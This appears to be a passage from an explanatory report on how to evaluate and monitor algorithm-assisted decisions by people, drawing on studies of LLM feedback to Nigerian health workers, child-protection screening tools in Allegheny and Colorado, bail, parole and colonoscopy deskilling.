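*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether better notes mean better decisions. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. The workers then read a language model's feedback and could revise the plan. A physician next examined and treated each patient independently, so the model's advice did not affect anyone's care. Afterwards, the physician judged both versions of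 the health worker's plan without knowing which was which.

The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Judged against laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia, the feedback didn't significantly increase the number of these conditions that the health workers' plans would have detected. Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

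If the health worker missed a symptom, it isn't in the note, so neither the reviewer nor the model can take it into account. Both may therefore rate a plan as good when it is wrong for the patient. The Kano study didn't follow patients whose treatment depended on the revised plans, so it can't show what would have happened to them. But it does show that reviews of notes are weak evidence about care.

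Counting deaths and hospital admissions would avoid the problem, but they are rare in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference. McKinney and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which outcomes that matter more to patients, such as death, also depend on many things besides the algorithm. A sensible compromise is to choose an outcome that patients would notice and the trial can detect, and to have someone check a sample of decisions against the patient's actual condition rather than the record. In child protection or bail, the people affected should also have a say in what counts. A family may care about an unnecessary investigation that the agency records as a case closed without harm.

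### Testing with bad advice

If an algorithm is right 95% of the time, a test with 100 ordinary cases will contain about five examples of bad advice, far too few to show how people respond to it. A test for high-stakes work should therefore include extra cases in which the algorithm is wrong.

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods make testing people and algorithm together a minimum requirement in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025). They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten historical patient cases, with different combinations of AI predictions and explanations. The AI's performance on these cases ranged from good to badly misleading. With every version of the tool, people did better than they would have alone when the AI was most accurate, and worse when it was most misleading. Averaging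 over ordinary cases could have hidden the harm from misleading predictions.

Results from a test with extra bad advice need reweighting before they can predict performance in ordinary use. Let q be the share of cases in which the advice is right. The joint accuracy is

q × (accuracy with right advice) + (1 − q) × (accuracy with wrong advice).

Suppose nurses are right 80% of the time alone, 92% of the time when the algorithm gives them correct advice, and 40% of the time when its advice is wrong. If the algorithm is right 95% of the time, nurses using it will be right about 89% of the time. If the algorithm is right only about 77% of the time, they will be right about 80% of the time, the same as without it, so the hospital should stop using the tool if its accuracy falls below that level.

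This example assumes that the nurses' unaided accuracy is 80% on both kinds of case. In practice, the cases that mislead an algorithm may also be harder for people, so the test should measure unaided accuracy on each kind separately. Participants may also become suspicious if the advice is wrong unusually often, and then resist bad advice better in the test than they would at work. Using many participants and giving each only a little bad advice can reduce this risk. Nobody should plant bad advice in the care of real patients, so these tests have to use past or simulated cases.

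### The best score the information allows

When people and an algorithm perform badly together, a designer needs to know whether the people used the information poorly or the information wasn't good enough. Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo and colleagues offer a way to tell in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). They compare participants' scores with a *rational benchmark*, the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees exactly what participants see and knows how it relates to the outcome.

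In the earlier example of 100 cases, the person alone got 80 right, the algorithm got 85, and their answers differed in 25. Suppose the screen also shows whether the algorithm's confidence is high or low.

| Algorithm's confidence | Disagreements | Algorithm right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Low | 10 | 3 | 7 |

An ideal decision-maker would follow the algorithm when its confidence is high and keep their own answer when its confidence is low. That gets 12 + 7 = 19 of the disagreements right, for a total of 89. Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would get 95, but the screen doesn't show enough information to do that, so it would be unfair to blame participants for scoring below 95.

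Suppose real participants follow the algorithm in only five disagreements and choose those five no better than chance. They will get about 81 cases right, eight fewer than the benchmark of 89. The framework splits this loss into two parts. Participants who also followed the algorithm only five times, but always when its confidence was high, would have got 83 right, so six of the eight lost cases come from following it too rarely. The other two come from choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. A designer who saw this result should first try to make people more willing to accept confident advice.

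The benchmark is also useful before the trial. If the ideal decision-maker would get 86 cases right and the algorithm alone gets 85, even perfect participants could beat the algorithm by only one case. The team running the trial should then improve the information participants will receive before paying anyone to take part.

Calculating the benchmark requires enough past cases to estimate how each piece of information relates to the outcome. The benchmark also counts only information that the researchers recorded, so a doctor who can examine the patient may know more than the supposedly ideal decision-maker and could beat the benchmark. Participants who were never told how reliable the algorithm's confidence is can't fairly be called irrational for ignoring it, though their loss still shows what they might gain from better training.

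### Effects that change with use

How people respond to an algorithm on the first day may be a poor guide to how they will respond after six months. They may learn when to trust it, start accepting all its advice or stop reading its warnings. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this possibility. It recommends measuring four effects, shown here for imaginary clinicians who are right 80% of the time if they have never had advice.

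| Effect | Comparison after six months | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Advice for the first time, against never having had it | 86% − 80% = +6 |
| Habituation | Advice all along, against advice for the first time | 82% − 86% = −4 |
| Global | Advice all along, against never having had it | 82% − 80% = +2 |
| Skilling | Advice withdrawn after long use, against never having had it | 77% − 80% = −3 |

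Institutions usually want to know the global effect, which is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. But knowing each effect separately helps them choose a remedy. If advice helps at first and the benefit then fades, as here, the institution could give refresher training or show advice only where it is most useful. If advice does harm at first but helps later, clinicians should practise with it on past cases before using it on patients. A negative skilling effect means people have become worse at deciding alone, which matters if the system fails.

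Randomising each case can mislead when people adapt to the advice. Suppose the imaginary clinicians see advice in half their cases and develop each habit half as strongly. They will be right 84% of the time with advice and 78.5% without it. The trial will show a benefit of 5.5 percentage points, although advice in every case would raise accuracy by only two. Wang and Baiocchi prove that a simple comparison of cases with and without advice is always biased if outcomes steadily improve or worsen as people see more advice. The Dane County trial randomised cases in this way. An earlier analysis found no sign that previous cases affected the judge's decisions, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

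They propose a *stepped double wedge* trial instead. One group always has the algorithm's advice and another never does. People in a third group start without the advice and gain it, while people in a fourth start with it and lose it, each at different times. In any month, the researchers can compare people who have just gained the advice with long-term users, and people who have just lost it with those who never had it.

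This design needs a lot of people. A trial with five periods has ten schedules, and each needs at least one person and preferably many more. An institution that has few staff or wants only the global effect would do better to assign each person to have advice either throughout the trial or not at all. It should still run the trial long enough to see whether the effect changes. At Penda, the reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% in the following seven weeks. Penda also sped up the software and coached clinicians during the study, so the improvement didn't come from practice alone.

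Wang and Baiocchi's design also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. If a vendor updates its model halfway through, a change in the results could come from the software or from the people using it, and researchers may not be able to tell which.

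## Watching the arrangement in use

A trial shows how an arrangement works only during the months of the trial. After launch, the cases change, developers update the model, and staff pick up new habits, lose old skills and come under new pressures. An institution should decide before launch which signs of change it will look for and how it will respond.

| What changes | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
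| The cases | The mix of cases shifts, or bad outcomes become more or less common at the same score | Recalibrate the model and check the threshold |
| The model or its data | Recalculated scores differ from those staff saw, or an input suddenly contains many more zeros | Stop showing the scores, fix them and review the affected cases |
| Habits | Staff agree with the advice more or less often, though the model and cases are the same | Review a sample of decisions, then change the training or the display |
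| Skills | Staff do worse than they used to on cases without advice | Schedule regular practice without advice |
| Pressures | Decisions shift around an election, a scandal or a new target | Change what people are rewarded or blamed for |

Child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides examples of most of these changes. Since August 2016, the county's hotline staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate, or "screen in". State law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations. The first version of the tool predicted whether a child would be reported again within two years if the county didn't investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Staff saw a single score from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the report. If the foster care score was 18 or more,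 the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", though a supervisor could overrule it.

The cases had begun to change before launch. The developers trained the model on reports from April 2010 to July 2014. In 2014, Pennsylvania widened both its legal definition of child abuse and the range of people who must report it, so the model had learned mostly from the old mix of calls.

### Sixteen months of wrong scores

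Some of the scores were wrong from August 2016 until December 2017, mainly because database queries returned zeros for information the county held. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Most of the scores staff saw were right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high.

Staff compensated for many of the low scores. Of the reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

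Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all reports the tool labelled mandatory and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were somewhat more sceptical of the mistaken labels but still followed most of them. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because a corrected score is a better prediction but can still be wrong, and staff also knew what the caller had said.

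It probably helped that staff could look up the family's history in the county's records, where the information was correct, and that they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The physicians who failed to notice a faulty AI while listening to heart sounds had no independent record to consult.

Staff can correct individual cases without discovering that the system is broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but they might also have trusted that summary and stopped checking the records. An easier safeguard is to recalculate a sample of recent scores every week and compare them with the originals. Some differences are normal because the county learns more about a family as a case develops, so the team should investigate when differences become more common or all involve the same input.

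### Overrides and racial disparity

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with a simulated policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more. It concluded that staff had cut the gap between Black and white children from 20 percentage points to 9. The county then reported errors in the data, and the researchers repeated the analysis. This table uses the corrected figures from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

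| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding still held, since the tool alone would have produced a much larger gap than staff did. The cut-off of 15 makes the tool look worse than most other cut-offs would, but in the original data staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

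The tool alone had seemed 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now think neither the tool alone nor staff using it has a clear advantage. They also doubt the accuracy measure is fair to staff. It counts an investigation as correct if the child later entered foster care or somebody reported the family again, but staff say they are trying to judge something else, such as whether the child is safe now.

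The table also shows that the gap barely changed when the tool arrived. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) used almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019 and found a larger improvement, estimating that the tool narrowed a 10.9-point gap by 3.3 points. Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

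Cheng's team credits staff with correcting the tool, while Rittenhouse's credits the tool with making staff more consistent, especially through the label that makes investigation the default. Both could be right, because Cheng's team compared staff using the tool with the tool alone, and Rittenhouse's compared staff before and after they got the tool.

The improvement also faded. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap fell sharply in the year the county introduced the tool and then grew again, except among the highest-scoring reports, where it stayed smaller. An evaluation that stopped after a year would have missed this. The cause is hard to identify because the county replaced the model in November 2018 and changed it at least twice in 2019. To tell whether its staff or its software caused a change, an agency should avoid updating the model and retraining staff at the same time,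 and should keep running the old model in the background for a while after introducing a new one.

### How hotline staff explain their decisions

Cheng's team also watched and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors in July 2021. Several complained that the tool gave too little weight to the allegation itself. One caseworker said it would ignore a report even if "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids". Another described a family the county had just investigated and found to be doing fine. An anonymous caller then made the same complaint, and the tool rated the family high risk again.

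Six caseworkers and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services. In one case the researchers observed, a family scored 20, the maximum, after using public mental health services more than 50 times. The child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in investigating the home. This is a real-life version of Meehl's broken leg, because the child's custody was a decisive fact that was objective, easy to check and missing from the score.

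These overrides could narrow the racial gap unintentionally, because Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average. One supervisor said the narrower gap was "not the intention, just the outcome", but five caseworkers said they did take into account racial bias in who gets reported.

The interviews are weaker evidence about why staff made the decisions in the 2016–18 data. They took place at least three years later, and the researchers showed participants figures on the racial gap before asking how they tried to be fair. But the accounts fit the evidence that staff relied on information outside the tool during the period when its scores were wrong.

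### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies can't show whether the tool made children safer, because the outcomes they measured, such as foster care, depend partly on the agency's own decisions. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, avoided this problem by using hospital records. From November 2020 to March 2022, they ran a trial involving 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. The teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care, but only for a randomly chosen half of households.

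Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 3 fewer per 100 children. This result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, and that result was just significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. The evidence is encouraging, but another trial could easily find a smaller effect.

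The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They weren't following the scores, since they investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and seeing the scores made them no more likely to investigate high-scoring children. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children that teams with the tool chose to investigate, compared with 6% for teams without it. The children that teams with the tool left alone also had fewer worrying hospital visits later.

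Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the current allegation. Teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family in their notes. The benefits were concentrated in reports the teams found difficult. This explanation is plausible, though nobody randomised what the teams discussed.

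The researchers also conclude that people with the tool would do better than the tool alone. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they do better than people alone, because the trial had no group in which the tool made the decisions. The researchers simulated such a group, using assumptions that favoured the tool. Its results were slightly worse than the real teams' results, but the difference was not statistically significant.

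### Where the studies agree and disagree

In both counties, staff considered the score but didn't always follow it, and their most useful contribution was information the tool didn't have. In both, staff using the tool also had smaller racial gaps in investigations than the tool alone would have had. The evidence from Colorado is thin, however, because only 170 of the children were Black.

The counties differed in how closely decisions followed the score. Before the tool arrived, Allegheny's staff investigated 58% of the reports that would have received a mandatory label. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such reports. In Colorado, the link between scores and investigations hardly changed. The most likely reason is how each county presented the score. Colorado's teams saw only a number, and their training included examples in which a high-scoring child should not be investigated. Allegheny's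 staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave a labelled family alone, but no approval to investigate a family with a low score.

Such a rule makes one kind of override harder than the other. That may be sensible if missing a child in danger is much worse than an unnecessary visit, but the agency should expect more investigations of labelled families, including those labelled wrongly.

### Elections and blame

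Outside pressure can change how people use an algorithm even when the algorithm and the cases stay the same. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they went back to their usual decisions soon afterwards.

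Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed, so the extra scrutiny doesn't seem to have made the judges better at using the advice. They were probably protecting themselves from blame, but a court that tracked only agreement with the algorithm might have thought they were learning to trust a good tool. Albright gave a similar explanation for the effect of Kentucky's lenient recommendations, though there the advice protected judges who released people.

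A court can detect this by plotting decisions on similar cases against the dates of elections and well-publicised crimes. Responding to it is harder because courts can't remove the pressure of elections, but they can publish figures on needless detention as well as on crimes by released defendants, so that voters see both kinds of error. Agencies with appointed staff have more control. They can review whether decisions were reasonable given what the person knew, instead of reviewing only the cases that ended badly.

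### Overrides in parole supervision

Parole officers in Georgia also override an algorithm that recommends standard, high or specialised supervision for people leaving prison. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, examined 8,352 people whose risk scores were close to a cut-off. Officers gave 1,254 of them stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended and gave 941 looser supervision.

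Stricter overrides were associated with a re-arrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower over three years, depending on which factors the analysis controlled for. Looser overrides were associated with no clear change. The researchers, one of whom works for the state agency that supervises parolees, conclude that officers' discretion is valuable.

The data support a weaker conclusion, because officers didn't choose whom to override at random. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers are strict with people they expect to reoffend, which would make the true benefit even larger. But the parolees who got stricter supervision were slightly older than those for whom officers followed the algorithm, and they had fewer past arrests for drug and property crimes. Both differences usually go with a lower risk of re-arrest. Assamidanov and Powell adjusted for these characteristics, but they couldn't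 adjust for anything missing from the records.

Even if stricter supervision did reduce re-arrests, it might have done so for anyone, so the reduction would not show that the officers are good at choosing who needs it. To test their judgement, the agency would have to compare re-arrests after their upgrades with re-arrests after the same number of upgrades chosen by the algorithm or at random.

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues, in which most judges did worse than the algorithm, made this kind of comparison. The parole study didn't, so its more favourable result may reflect the extra supervision rather than better judgement.

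### Losing the ability to decide alone

Allegheny's staff caught many wrong scores partly because they had worked without a score before. That protection weakens as the county replaces them with people who have always had the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which studied screening at a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had screened calls before the tool arrived.

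This suggests that an agency with high turnover could lose its ability to notice a fault even if no individual worker gets worse at the job. It doesn't prove that the tool stopped new workers from developing judgement. Beginners might rely on any available guidance, and might have made worse decisions without the score.

The best-known evidence that individuals can get worse comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced software for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95%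 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors might instead have grown used to the software's prompts and searched less carefully, a habit that a reminder could correct. A trial that withdraws advice from some long-term users, as Wang and Baiocchi propose, would give a clearer answer.

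Hospitals can protect themselves without waiting for that trial. Each month, they can have staff handle a small share of past or low-risk cases without the algorithm's advice and track the results. New staff could spend their first months deciding each case before they see its score. If unaided performance falls, the hospital will need more practice sessions, or at least a plan for when the software fails.

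### Why the override rate is not enough

Many of these checks depend on knowing when people depart from the algorithm, but monitoring only the share of recommendations that staff override is not enough. Suppose two units each handle 1,000 cases with the same algorithm, which is right in 850 cases in each unit. Both units override it in 10% of cases.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
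| Overrides that corrected an error | 80 | 20 |
| Overrides that replaced a right answer | 20 | 80 |
| Algorithm's errors left in place | 70 | 130 |
| Correct final decisions | 910 | 790 |

Unit A gets 60 more cases right than the algorithm would alone, and Unit B gets 60 fewer. A manager who saw only the override rate would treat them alike. If the manager told both to override half as often and each kept the same mix of good and bad overrides, Unit A would fall to 880 correct decisions and Unit B would rise to 820.

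The rate can still act as an alarm. If it suddenly drops to almost nothing, staff may have stopped checking, and if it doubles after a software update, the new model may be faulty. Either way, somebody has to read the cases to find out.

Even the rate depends on what one counts. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors in Allegheny screened out 21% of children with a mandatory label. Going by De-Arteaga's figures, staff screened out 34% of labelled reports. The two teams studied different periods, excluded different cases and used different versions of the scores.

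Some overrides never appear in the records. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, mostly in Virginia. Officers there can formally override a risk tool's recommendation if they give the court a written reason. They can also change the recommendation by changing the answers they enter. One of the tool's questions is whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week, and one officer argued that untaxed work should count. An officer who answers "yes" for someone with an undeclared job may lower the score, and the file will then show that the officer followed the algorithm's recommendation.

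Missing scores can mislead too. Some of the officers suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined an interview, to avoid arranging it. Without the interview there was no score, and a judge might infer from the missing score that the defendant had refused to cooperate. An agency should record why a score is missing. It should also occasionally have two officers complete the tool independently for the same person.

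### What to record

Five records make it possible to tell Unit A from Unit B:

- What the person thought before seeing the advice. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether they agreed with the algorithm or gave in to it. Allegheny's caseworkers already make a recommendation before they run the tool, so saving it would take little extra effort.
- The advice exactly as it appeared on the screen, with the model's version and inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the faulty scores only because the county still had the ones staff had seen.
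- The final decision, who made it and when. The date shows whether decisions change around an election or a software update.
- The reason for any override, in a sentence. If twenty caseworkers write that the tool ignored a recent investigation, the developers know what to fix.
- What happened afterwards, and whether the decision itself prevented anyone from finding out.

The outcome is the hardest to obtain, partly because of selective labels. A county that leaves a family alone may also never hear about harm to the child. An agency can partly make up for missing outcomes by asking experienced reviewers to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the algorithm's advice or the original decision. Fifty overrides from each unit would be more than enough to distinguish a unit whose overrides are right 80% of the time from one whose overrides are right 20% of the time, since the margin of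 error would be about 11 percentage points. The sample should also include cases in which staff followed the advice, because those contain the algorithm's errors that staff missed.

Reviewers can also be wrong, and they see only what is in the file. Hospital records, such as those used in the Colorado trial, provide a check that doesn't depend on the agency's opinion of the family.

The people making the decisions need this information too. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's screeners never learned what happened to the families they had or hadn't sent for investigation, which left them little chance to improve. Regular feedback on a mixed sample of cases would help them learn which of their overrides tend to be right. The sample needs to be mixed because hearing only about the disasters would probably teach them to investigate everyone.
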